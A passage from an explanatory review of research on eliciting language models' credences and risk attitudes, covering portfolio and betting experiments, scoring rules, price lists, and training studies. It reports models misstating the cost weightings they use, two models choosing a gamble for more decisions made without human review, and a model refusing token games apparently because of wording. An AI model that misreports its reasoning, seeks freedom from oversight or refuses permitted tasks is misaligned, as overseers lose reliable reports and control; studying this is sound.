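Every model gave a higher probability to a portfolio with more return and less risk, and most models rarely showed preference cycles. But changes that should have made no difference often affected their choices. When offered two identical portfolios, most models strongly favored one position. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed the odds between the original two. Buchanan and Foster score the stability of these odds from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning no change. Scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.12 means the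 odds changed by a factor of about 15.

Position mattered most in close choices. The open-weight models never chose by position when one portfolio was clearly better. They chose the same position in both orders 14% of the time when the portfolios involved a tradeoff, and 42% of the time when the portfolios had roughly equal utility. This is a problem for betting experiments, which locate a credence by finding the point where the model is indifferent.

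The estimates also changed with the prompt's wording. Buchanan and Foster tested four small models to compare their standard prompt with a compact version, a reworded version and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Standard | Compact | Reworded | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
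| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |

Llama was among the most risk-averse models under the standard prompt but almost risk-neutral under the compact one. Asking for reasoning made its preference for the first position much stronger. The much larger Gemma 4 31B varied less, staying between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across the three wordings.

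Buchanan and Foster also set a risk attitude by fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights). They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to match the logit gaps implied by a β of 0.0001 and another to match those implied by a β of 0.0045, and trained both to ignore position and irrelevant options. On new pairs of portfolios, the estimated β values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The paper reports that both targets fall inside the 95% confidence intervals, but its standard errors imply that they fall slightly outside, though the misses are too small to matter in practice. Both versions treated identical portfolios almost equally, so training can remove at least some of the position effect.

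### Recovering costs from reports and decisions

In the portfolio task, the prompt supplies the risks. If a model has to judge the probability itself, its logits for accepting and refusing a bet reflect both its credence and its utilities, so the logits alone don't separate the two. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues took the model's stated probability as its belief and worked out what preferences would explain its decisions.

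The researchers gave GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients in four medical settings: heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The model stated the probability of a condition in one conversation and, in another, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers then estimated how heavily the model penalized a missed condition and a deferral, relative to a false alarm.

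Suppose a missed condition carries a penalty of 4, a false alarm 1 and a deferral 0.5. If the condition has probability *p*, ruling it out has an expected penalty of 4*p* and diagnosing it has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*. The expected penalty is lowest if the model rules the condition out when *p* is below 12.5%, diagnoses it when *p* is above 50%, and defers in between. Researchers can work backwards from the two probabilities at which a model's decisions switch to infer the ratios between the penalties. Yamin and colleagues used a statistical version of this method that allows for some random choices.

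The fitted weightings of missed conditions against false alarms predicted 61% of decisions for Llama, the lowest figure, and 82% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the highest. When the researchers asked the models what weightings they were using, the answers predicted only 24% to 58%. The models generally overstated how heavily they weighed missed conditions against false alarms, so asking a model about its priorities is a poor substitute for measuring them.

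Some of the agreement was easy to get because several models deferred almost every time, and a rule with almost no penalty for deferring will match such a model whatever its probabilities are. The models were also asked whether they could "make a decision", and "No" counted as a deferral. A model might answer "No" because it tends to disclaim competence on medical questions, without weighing the consequences of deciding or deferring.

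Adding the model's own stated probability to the decision prompt raised the match to between 85% and 100%, but it also made the models defer less, which raised the fitted cost of deferral. Showing a model its probability is therefore a poor test of whether it was already using that probability.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved in the requested direction, though some moved too little and others too far. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, in 25% with minimal reasoning, and most often for DeepSeek-R1. In experiments like that of Pal and colleagues, who told models to bet with linear or logarithmic utility, the models may therefore not have followed the instruction.

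Random noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% on average changed the main cost estimates by at most 2.5%. Systematic errors are a bigger problem. Suppose a model acts on a credence of 0.4 whenever it states 0.2, and switches from ruling out a condition to diagnosing it at that point. Its real cost ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, but the method will estimate 0.8/0.2, or 4. The decisions could still fit perfectly, because different costs can offset any distortion that keeps the patients in the same order. The method infers preferences by assuming that the stated probabilities are the model's beliefs, so a good fit can't establish that they are.

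### What each remedy assumes

One way to account for risk attitude when inferring a credence from bets is to measure it first, using gambles with known chances, and then use the result to interpret bets on uncertain events. This assumes that a model's risk attitude is the same in both tasks. Ge and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing stated chances with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, from which a model had to estimate the chances. GPT-5.1 stayed near risk neutrality, with σ at 0.87 for stated chances and 1.01 for payoff histories. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0.93 to 1.57, which is risk-seeking. Correcting for Gemini's risk attitude based on its choices with stated chances would have moved the inferred credences in the wrong direction.

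Changes in wording can cause a similar error. If the gambles imply a threshold of 0.75 for an even bet but the wording of the later bet lowers it to 0.6, the experimenter will assign a credence of 0.75 to a model that is exactly indifferent, when its credence is really 0.6. The safest course is to match the wording and stakes of the two tasks and repeat the measurement with several prompts. Researchers can also swap the options in half of the trials, as *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) did in lotteries for 54 models.

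Another option is to estimate credences and risk attitude together from many bets. The −1/*w* agent with $200 and a credence of 0.6 accepts even bets of up to $40. An agent with the same wealth, logarithmic utility and a credence of 0.55 has about the same limit, so the two are hard to distinguish using even bets alone. At odds of 2:1, the −1/*w* agent accepts stakes of up to $80 and the logarithmic agent up to about $126. Varying both the odds and the stakes therefore distinguishes the two explanations, provided the list of possible utility functions includes the right one.

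Real models also make mistakes, which a joint estimate can confuse with preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, addressed this in three games about cooperation. Their method estimates how much a model values its own earnings, its partner's earnings, equality and the environment. At the same time, it estimates how precisely the model chooses, how far it plans ahead, how often it repeats itself and how often it picks at random. A small contribution to a shared pot could reflect indifference to the partner or poor planning. If the data fit both explanations, the estimates for each are less certain.

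The three models' measured preferences didn't carry over well between tasks. In 15 separate preference tests, ten established and five designed for the study, the models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own, but in the games they gave it almost no weight. Even models instructed to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

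Abels and colleagues didn't estimate credences, because they told the models how their partners would behave. Their utility function is also linear in money, so it can't represent risk aversion. In one game, players may lose part of their earnings if they contribute too little, and contributions also help the environment. A risk-averse model might contribute to avoid the loss, and the method could wrongly attribute this to environmental concern. Adding a risk parameter would help, but estimating it would require more varied choices.

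A joint estimate also assumes one utility function applies across all questions. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* by asking six models how much a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If the person would pay $200 for one room and $160 for another, and both have the same listed price, a $40 discount on the second should make them equally attractive. The models' answers about willingness to pay and about discounts disagreed by large amounts, and no single utility function could reproduce them. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about their own choices. But if a model's utilities change between prompts, a joint estimate may record the change as a difference in belief.

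It is also possible to design a choice so that risk attitude cancels. Suppose a model can have $100 if an event happens, or $100 with a stated chance *q*. If its credence in the event is *p*, the difference in expected utility is

(p − q) × (u(100) − u(0))

When a model chooses between a prize that depends on an event and the same prize with a stated probability *q*, it should prefer the bet on the event exactly when its own probability for the event, *p*, is above *q*, however risk-averse it is. Loss aversion doesn't affect the choice because neither option involves a loss. Probability weighting doesn't affect it either if the model applies the same weights to both chances. Wang and colleagues used this design to find out what phrases such as "likely" mean to a model, by offering it a choice between a stated percentage chance of a prize and a "likely" chance of the same prize.

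This design still assumes that the $100 is worth the same to the model whether or not the event happens, and that the model treats its own probability estimate like a stated probability. The results from payoff histories cast doubt on the second assumption for conversational models. A prompt that changes the model's risk attitude should have little effect on the result, because both options appear in the same prompt and pay the same prize. The order of the options matters more, because it influences choices most near the value of *q* at which the model is indifferent, which is the value the experimenter is trying to find. If a model picks whichever option comes first for every *q* between 0.5 and 0.7, one order will give a credence of 0.5 and the other 0.7. Averaging them gives 0.6, but the model's choices support only a range from 0.5 to 0.7.

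## Choosing a method for eliciting the probability

An experimenter has to elicit a model's probability before comparing it with the model's choices. Economists who study people often pay them under a scheme in which a person expects to earn the most by reporting their real credence. They call such a scheme incentive compatible. The schemes differ in the assumptions they require about a person's attitude to risk, and in how well people understand them.

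### Scoring rules

Suppose a person reports a probability *q* for an event and receives a penalty equal to the distance between the report and the outcome, which is 1 − *q* if the event happens and *q* if it doesn't. This rule rewards exaggeration. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, solves the problem. The penalty under this quadratic score is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. A person with credence *p* then expects a penalty of

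p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The reported probability *q* affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals the credence *p* and positive otherwise. With a credence of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.22 for reporting 0.8 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's real credence gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, describes several strictly proper rules besides the quadratic. The logarithmic rule scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, so a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it occurs. Forecasting tournaments also use proper rules to rank forecasters by accuracy.

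These rules guarantee honesty only from people who are risk neutral. Suppose an experimenter pays $100 × (1 − penalty). Reporting 0.7 then earns $91 if the event happens and $51 if it doesn't, while reporting 0.5 earns $75 either way. A cautious person can therefore use a report near 0.5 as insurance. Setting the derivative of expected utility to zero gives the best report:

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(x₁)/u′(x₀)]

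Here x₁ is the payment if the event happens, x₀ is the payment if it doesn't, and u′ is the value of an extra dollar at each payment level. When *q* is above 0.5, x₁ is larger than x₀, so an extra dollar is worth less to a risk-averse person if the event happens. This makes the last ratio less than 1, which pulls the report toward 0.5. A person with logarithmic utility, no other money and a credence of 0.7 should report about 0.62, the same as a risk-neutral person with a credence of 0.62.

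### Paying in chances of a prize

Experimenters can shrink the payments, correct for a separately measured risk attitude, or reward people with chances of winning a fixed prize. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, developed a version of the last method in which a person reports a probability *q* and the experimenter calculates the squared error once the outcome is known. The experimenter then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays the prize if the error is smaller than that number. A squared error of 0.09 therefore gives the person a 91% chance of winning.

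Under this rule, the person either wins the prize or doesn't, so only the overall chance of winning matters and risk aversion has no effect, just as in a choice between two chances of the same prize. The chance of winning equals 1 minus the expected quadratic penalty, so it is largest when the report is honest. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, people's reports were closer to the true probability under this rule than under the ordinary quadratic score. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result when different people used each rule.

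The binarized rule still assumes that people combine their own credence with a stated chance as if both were lottery odds. For example, suppose someone gives an event 70% and is offered a 91% chance of the prize if it happens and a 51% chance if it doesn't. The rule assumes they value this offer the same as a 79% chance of the prize. Healy notes that most experiments testing this assumption have found evidence against it, although studies of scoring rules, such as Hossain and Okui's, have been more favorable.

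### Matching probabilities and price lists

The matching probabilities method is based on a choice between a prize if an event happens and the same prize with a stated chance. Risk attitude cancels out in this choice. The person reports a probability *q* for the event, and the experimenter draws a random number *r* between 0 and 1. If *r* is below *q*, the person gets the prize if the event happens. If *r* is above *q*, they get the prize with probability *r*.

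Someone with a credence of 0.7 can only lose by misreporting. If they report 0.5 and the draw is 0.6, they get a 60% chance of the prize when they would rather have had the bet. If they report 0.9 and the draw is 0.8, they are stuck with the bet when they could have had an 80% chance. Their expected chance of winning is

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 + q)/2

because the draws above *q* average (1 + *q*)/2. This is highest when *q* equals *p*, and any other report lowers it by (*q* − *p*)²/2. The table compares the two methods for a person with a credence of 0.7.

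| Report | Chance of winning, binarized rule | Chance of winning, matching probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| 0.6 | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.7 | 79.0% | 74.5% |
| 0.8 | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.9 | 75.0% | 72.5% |

Reporting 0.5 lowers the expected chance of winning by 0.02 under matching probabilities and by 0.04 under the binarized rule, so neither method gives people much reason to be precise.

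Economists often present the same method as a price list, a table of choices in which one option stays fixed and the other improves from row to row. In Healy's version, the fixed option is a bet that pays $8 if the event happens. The alternative is a stated chance of winning $8, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last, one percentage point per row. The person chooses an option in every row, and the experimenter pays out the choice from one row picked at random. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in the event should take the bet in the first 69 rows and the stated chance from row 71 on. The row where they change is their switch point. Reporting a false switch point would leave them with the option they like less in at least one row, so they can see that honesty is best without combining any probabilities.

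Many price lists offer sure amounts of money instead of chances, so the answers again depend on risk attitude. Charles Holt and Susan Laury popularized price lists as a way to measure risk attitude. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) describes a common form, in which the switch point is the sure sum a person finds as good as a lottery. If someone's utility is the square root of money and their credence is 0.7, a bet that pays $100 is worth $49 to them. An experimenter who ignored risk attitude would infer a credence of 0.49.

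*On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) applies the method to people's confidence in their own estimates. Participants chose between receiving $3 if their estimate was within three percentage points of the true value and receiving $3 with a given probability. The probability at which they were indifferent measured how confident they were in their estimate.

### When explaining the incentives makes reports worse

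Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the binarized rule works on people. They told students the chance that a red urn had been selected over a blue one, such as 8 in 10, and asked them to report the probability of red. The students could win $8, and the correct answer was the number they had been given.

All the students learned that accurate reports would maximize their chance of winning. One group also saw what each report would earn under either outcome, and 41.5% of its reports were false. Adding a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced the figure to 32.5%. When the instructions left out the numerical incentives, 21.7% of reports were false.

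The errors in the first group leaned toward 50%. A student who had been told 80% and reported it had a 96% chance of winning if the urn was red and a 36% chance if it was blue. Reporting 70% changed those chances to 91% and 51%. This lowered the overall chance by only one percentage point, from 84% to 83%, and it looks like good protection against the urn being blue. Some students reported 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance. Students' measured risk attitudes did not predict who misreported, so the binarized rule may have removed the effect of risk attitudes, as intended, but introduced another source of error.

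Danz and colleagues also ran a version in which students learned the incentives only through feedback after each round. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In another version, students chose among the pairs of chances without reporting a belief, and most failed to pick the pair with the best overall chance. These results suggest that the students understood the question and that the incentives distorted their answers.

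Matching probabilities has a similar weakness. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) found that revealing the method's incentives increased false reports, which she attributed to misunderstanding. In a review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular methods for eliciting beliefs discourage truthful answers.

### Adapting the methods to language models

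Hardly anyone seems to have used the binarized rule or matching probabilities on a language model. The closest experiment is the one in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* on the word "likely", but it didn't measure the models' credence in any particular event.

A few researchers have put a scoring rule in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of a medical condition, with and without telling them that squared error would determine their score. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, mentioning the score changed the answers about as much as asking the same question again. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed much more. The stable answers could mean that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were already reporting their credences, or that they ignored the score. It is also unclear whether a promised score or payment motivates a model at all.

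A price list avoids asking for a number, but the layout of the list could affect the result. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave four models 25 budget decisions, either one at a time or all in one prompt. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B made less consistent choices when they saw all the decisions at once, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were unaffected. Replacing free answers with multiple choice also made the two small models less consistent. Asking a small model about one row at a time is therefore safer. Using a separate conversation for each row is also a stricter test for any model, because a model that can see its earlier answers can produce a neat switch point just by continuing the pattern.

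Some models don't have a single switch point. In *Cash or Comfort?*, a 2025 study of how much money models would accept for inconveniences such as waiting, some models accepted smaller sums but turned down €10, €100 or €1,000. The study fits a smooth curve to the choices and takes its midpoint as the price. An experimenter could do the same with probabilities, but the midpoint would hide the reversals, so the experimenter should also report how often each model switches exactly once.

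Matching probabilities can also go wrong if a model avoids unknown odds. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested for this with two urns, one containing 25 red and 25 black balls and the other containing 50 balls in unknown proportions. Drawing red won the same prize from either urn. Most of the models, which included small versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, almost always chose the known urn, a much stronger preference than people usually show. Such a model might treat a stated 40% chance of winning as equal to a bet on an event it considers 50% likely, so the method would give a credence of 0.4 instead of 0.5. A second price list, on the event *not* happening, can help detect the problem. If both switch points are 0.4, they add up to 0.8 instead of 1, which suggests that the model avoids unknown odds.

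A plain question may be good enough for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder inferred a belief from many of a model's answers and decisions, then checked how well a single stated probability could replace it. In the best models, the stated probability retained over 90% of the inferred belief's ability to predict the model's other responses, but it retained much less in weak models. Given how people reacted to explanations of incentives, it makes sense to start with a plain question and add a scoring rule as a separate condition.

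### Reports against nine decisions

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared probabilities reported under a quadratic score with decisions that work much like a short price list. They showed each model a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a positive or negative outcome, followed by a new case. In one prompt, they asked for the probability that the new case was positive, gave the scoring formula, and explained that an honest report would maximize the expected score.

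Other prompts asked the model to label the case positive or negative, given the penalty for each kind of mistake. The penalties for a false positive and a false negative added up to 10, and varying the split produced nine decision thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. A model with a credence of 0.64 should choose "positive" at every threshold up to 0.6 and "negative" from 0.7 on, so its switch point reveals its credence to within 0.1.

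The report and the switch point should agree because the quadratic score is equivalent to a sum of such decisions. Suppose someone reports *q* and acts on it at every possible threshold. If the event happens, they have wrongly chosen "negative" at each threshold above *q*. When the loss from a false negative is 1 minus the threshold, these losses add up to (1 − *q*)²/2, which is half the quadratic penalty. If the event doesn't happen, and the loss from a false positive is the threshold itself, the losses add up to *q*²/2, which is again half the penalty.

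The true probability was known for every case, so Sun and colleagues could also measure how much each model's mistakes cost. They compared the action the model chose with the best action and with the action its reported probability implied. Writing L for an action's expected cost at the true probability, they define

total regret = L(chosen) − L(best)

belief loss = L(implied) − L(best)

optimization residual = L(chosen) − L(implied)

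Total regret is the sum of the belief loss and the residual. Suppose the true probability is 0.35, a false positive costs 3 and a false negative costs 7. "Positive" has an expected cost of 0.65 × 3 = 1.95 and "negative" has an expected cost of 0.35 × 7 = 2.45, so "positive" is better. If a model reports 0.25, which is below the 0.3 threshold for choosing "positive", its report implies "negative" and the belief loss is 2.45 − 1.95 = 0.5. If the model then chooses "negative", the residual is 0 and all of the regret comes from the report. If it chooses "positive", the residual is −0.5 and the total regret is 0. A negative residual means the model chose a better action than the one its report implied, perhaps because it used a different probability when it acted.

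The table gives results for six of the models and settings. The regrets are for the hardest cases, which have five features. Each regret is averaged over the nine thresholds and given as a share of the largest possible regret. The figures may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model and reasoning setting | Single switch point, no features | Single switch point, five features | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimization residual |
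|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 100% | 100% | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 100% | 98.4% | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 100% | 95.5% | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 85.3% | 84.1% | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Llama 4 Scout, thinking | 100% | 56.3% | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, none | 71.4% | 44.5% | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

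When the table had one feature or none, several models that reasoned before answering made no costly mistakes at any threshold. GPT-5.5 without reasoning and Qwen 3.6 often switched back and forth between choices even with no features, when they only had to read off a frequency. Sun and colleagues compared reported probabilities with switch points only where a model switched once. This excludes more than half of Qwen's cases with five features, including those where its behavior was hardest to explain by a single credence.

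Some of the belief loss may come from a disagreement about method. The true probability depended only on how many features a case had, but the prompt didn't mention this, so a model could reasonably have looked for past cases with exactly the same features. When Sun and colleagues used the frequency among exact matches as the correct answer, total regret for five features fell by 25% on average. For GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, it fell from 0.021 to about zero.

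Sun and colleagues tested whether a residual came from poor decisions or from a different belief by giving GPT-5.5 its own reported probability before it chose. The table shows the share of choices that matched the action implied by that probability.

| What the model saw when it chose | No reasoning | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence only | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| The evidence and its own report | 89.9% | 99.8% |
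| Its own report only | 87.7% | 100% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 followed a supplied probability almost perfectly, so its few mismatches in separate conversations probably came from using slightly different probabilities in each. Without reasoning, it went against the supplied probability 10% to 12% of the time, barely less often than when it saw only the evidence. Most likely it struggled to apply the costs, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out that it didn't fully accept the supplied number. A betting experiment on a model that answers without reasoning should include a condition that supplies the probability, because a similar share of the model's mismatches could be mistakes in applying the payoffs.

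### Training beliefs and decisions separately

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains that a proper scoring rule can also serve as a training reward for models that state their confidence in an answer. The score then changes the model's weights, so it can influence the model's reports whether or not the model has a preference for points. But this kind of training rewards accurate reports without requiring the model to use them when it acts.

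Sun and colleagues tested whether training a model to report accurate probabilities would improve its decisions, and vice versa. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. They rewarded one version for accurate probabilities, another for good decisions, and a third for both, in separate examples. A fourth reported a probability and then, in the same conversation, was rewarded for choosing the action that the probability implied.

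The tasks used the feature tables, weather descriptions for forecasting hail, and clinical notes about patients who might have a respiratory infection. The table gives the change in regret for the last two tasks when the model reported and decided in separate conversations. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Reward | Hail: belief loss | Hail: total regret | Clinical: belief loss | Clinical: total regret |
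|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.079 | −0.025 |
| Good decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.035 | −0.180 |
| Both, in separate examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.069 | −0.153 |
| Accurate report, then matching action | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.076 | −0.042 |

Training on probabilities made the reports much more accurate but improved the decisions only slightly. In the hail task, the share of decisions that matched the reports fell by 16 percentage points, because the reports changed and the decisions largely didn't change with them. A developer who improved a model's calibration this way could make its stated probabilities a worse guide to what it does.

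Rewarding the model for following its own report didn't solve this. It reduced total regret in the hail task by 0.122 when the report was still in the conversation, but by only 0.008 when it wasn't. In separate conversations, agreement between reports and decisions fell by 33 points. The model had learned to use a number it could see in the conversation rather than to base both its reports and its choices on one credence. Training on reporting and choosing in separate examples carried over better. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were broadly similar.

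Training on decisions alone greatly improved the decisions in the hail and clinical tasks, but improved the reported probabilities much less. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action without forming a better belief. However, the improvement in the clinical task carried over to new problems that added the option of deferring the decision and used different thresholds. Doing well on those problems requires distinguishing likely cases from borderline and unlikely ones. The model may therefore have learned something that works like a credence when it decides, even though asking for a probability doesn't reveal it.

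## Whether the stakes are real to the model

Paying people for their choices gives them a reason to care which outcome they get and to think carefully. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) tested whether people choose differently when the money is imaginary.

In Holt and Laury's experiment, each participant made ten choices between a safe gamble that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff was the same for both gambles and rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person would take the safe gamble four times and then switch. Holt and Laury also multiplied the payoffs by 20, 50 or 90. Most participants first made the choices with these larger amounts as imaginary money, then made them again for cash.

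| Payoffs | Average safe choices, cash | Average safe choices, imaginary money |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | – |
| 20 times larger | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 times larger | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 times larger | 7.2 | 5.3 |

People became much more cautious as the cash grew, but hardly changed when the money was imaginary. Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected that participants faced the large cash gambles only after the small cash and imaginary ones, so order might explain part of the difference. Holt and Laury answered with a 2005 follow-up, also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, in which separate groups each saw only one version. Making the payoffs 20 times larger raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 for cash, and from 5.6 to 5.7 for imaginary money.

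One extra safe choice means that a person needed a chance of winning about 10 percentage points higher before taking the risky gamble. An experimenter who measured these people's caution with large imaginary payoffs, then used that measurement to interpret large paid bets, would therefore underestimate their credences by about 10 points.

Experimenters can make the stakes real for people by paying them. A language model owns nothing, and if an experimenter opened an account for it, the model's user or developer would control the money. In their study of budget decisions, Wang and colleagues recommend describing a payment scheme anyway and telling the model to maximize its hypothetical payoff. They also suggest that models need incentives less than people do, because a system with no utility function of its own has no motive to misreport. But such a system would also have no motive to prefer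 a winning bet.

### Four kinds of stake

Experiments on models use several kinds of stake, which reach the model in different ways.

| Stake | Example | How it can affect the model |
|---|---|---|
| Points named in a prompt | Todasco's LLMCoin | Words in the conversation |
| A promised consequence outside the conversation | Tokens that supposedly decide how much computing power a model gets | Words in the conversation |
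| A consequence that someone carries out | Gains and losses in a real trading account | Words in the conversation, plus any results the model sees later |
| A reward during training | A score for accurate probabilities | Changes to the model's weights |

If a sincere promise and a false one appear in identical prompts, a model run with the same settings has the same chance of producing each possible reply in both cases. Keeping the promise can therefore affect only the choices the model makes after it sees the result. Similarly, economists avoid deceiving human participants because people who expect the stated payment rules to be false stop basing their choices on the payments.

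*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) separates stakes that exist only in the text of a conversation from "emulated stakes", which a model inherits through training. A model with an emulated stake acts as though something matters to it, even when nobody has offered it a reward. Anagnou and Salge say an agent has a stake in something if it acts differently when that thing is under threat. Under this behavioral definition, researchers can test whether a model has a stake in a promised payoff by changing the promise and seeing whether its choices change.

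### Tokens that decide something

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, published by researchers at Rethink Priorities in November 2026, reports a test in which nine models chose between a sure number of tokens and a fifty-fifty gamble worth 10 tokens on average. The tokens were an invented currency, unrelated to the units of text that a model reads. The researchers varied the sure amount in steps of one token to find the point where each model was indifferent between the two options. A model that maximizes its average payoff, and takes the sure option in a tie, refuses 9 tokens and accepts 10, so its estimated indifference point is 9.5.

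At first the tokens had no use, and the models chose on behalf of themselves, a person or another AI. Five models were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. The point of indifference fell by 1.82 tokens for Kimi K3, 1.14 for GLM-5.2, 1.10 for Claude Opus 5, 0.84 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.39 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other four models showed no meaningful difference.

The researchers then attached consequences to the tokens. In one version, more tokens meant more GPU cores (processors that run AI models) for the recipient. In another, more tokens meant stronger "steering" of the recipient's future responses toward helpful and aligned behavior. When the recipient was a person, each token was worth $10. The table shows how far, in tokens, each consequence moved the point of indifference. Negative numbers mean more caution, and an asterisk marks a shift that was statistically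 significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Model | Itself, GPU cores | Itself, steering | Another AI, GPU cores | Another AI, steering | A person, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.51* | −1.06* | −0.89* | −1.18* | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.22* | −0.31* | −0.25* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.67* |
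| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.10 | −0.45* | 0.14* | −0.26* | −0.35* |
| Kimi K3 | −0.29* | −0.73* | −0.28 | −0.59* | 0.39* |
| GLM-5.2 | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.27* | −0.24* | 0.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.06 | −0.32* | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | unusable | unusable | unusable | −0.10* |

Eight of the nine models responded to at least one consequence, and 18 of the 20 significant shifts were toward caution. Most of the shifts were small, and only two exceeded one token, both for Opus 5 when the tokens controlled steering. A separate analysis in the same paper compared Opus 5's choices with those it made in bare numerical gambles of similar size and found no effect of context in any token condition.

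People also became more cautious when Holt and Laury paid them, but the resemblance doesn't show that the models expected to receive anything. The researchers did not try to convince the models that the payoffs would arrive, and the benchmark's frontier models also grew more cautious as purely imaginary sums rose. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, valued gambles at 10% below their average payoff when that payoff was $10 and at 24% below when it was $10 million. This range of payoffs is far wider than Holt and Laury's, but the pattern looks more like people's choices with cash than their choices with imaginary money. The researchers suggest that models may have learned this pattern from human data, or that safety training makes them more careful when more is at stake.

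A model may also not value the promised payoff. In one scenario, Opus 5 chose between making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and a fifty-fifty gamble between 80 and 10. It took the 14 and explained, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake." If that explanation is accurate, its refusal to gamble isn't evidence of how it treats risk. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini were offered a sure 34 in the same scenario. They calculated that the gamble would average 45 and took it.

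The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to play when the tokens were its own, even when they had no use. It also refused the scenario about its autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble was listed first, but only 1% of the time when the sure option was. A real objection to the stakes shouldn't depend on the order of the options, so the researchers suspect that the wording triggered the refusals.

### Preferences without effort

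A model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highest. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another, or enacting one of two policies. They fitted a utility ranking to some of these choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94% of the time on average, so the models' preferences were highly consistent.

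Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, Zhou and Ackerman compared an entry written for an outcome in the top third of that model's ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Three AI judges picked the better entry without knowing which outcome each had been written for.

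| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version | Significant results, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
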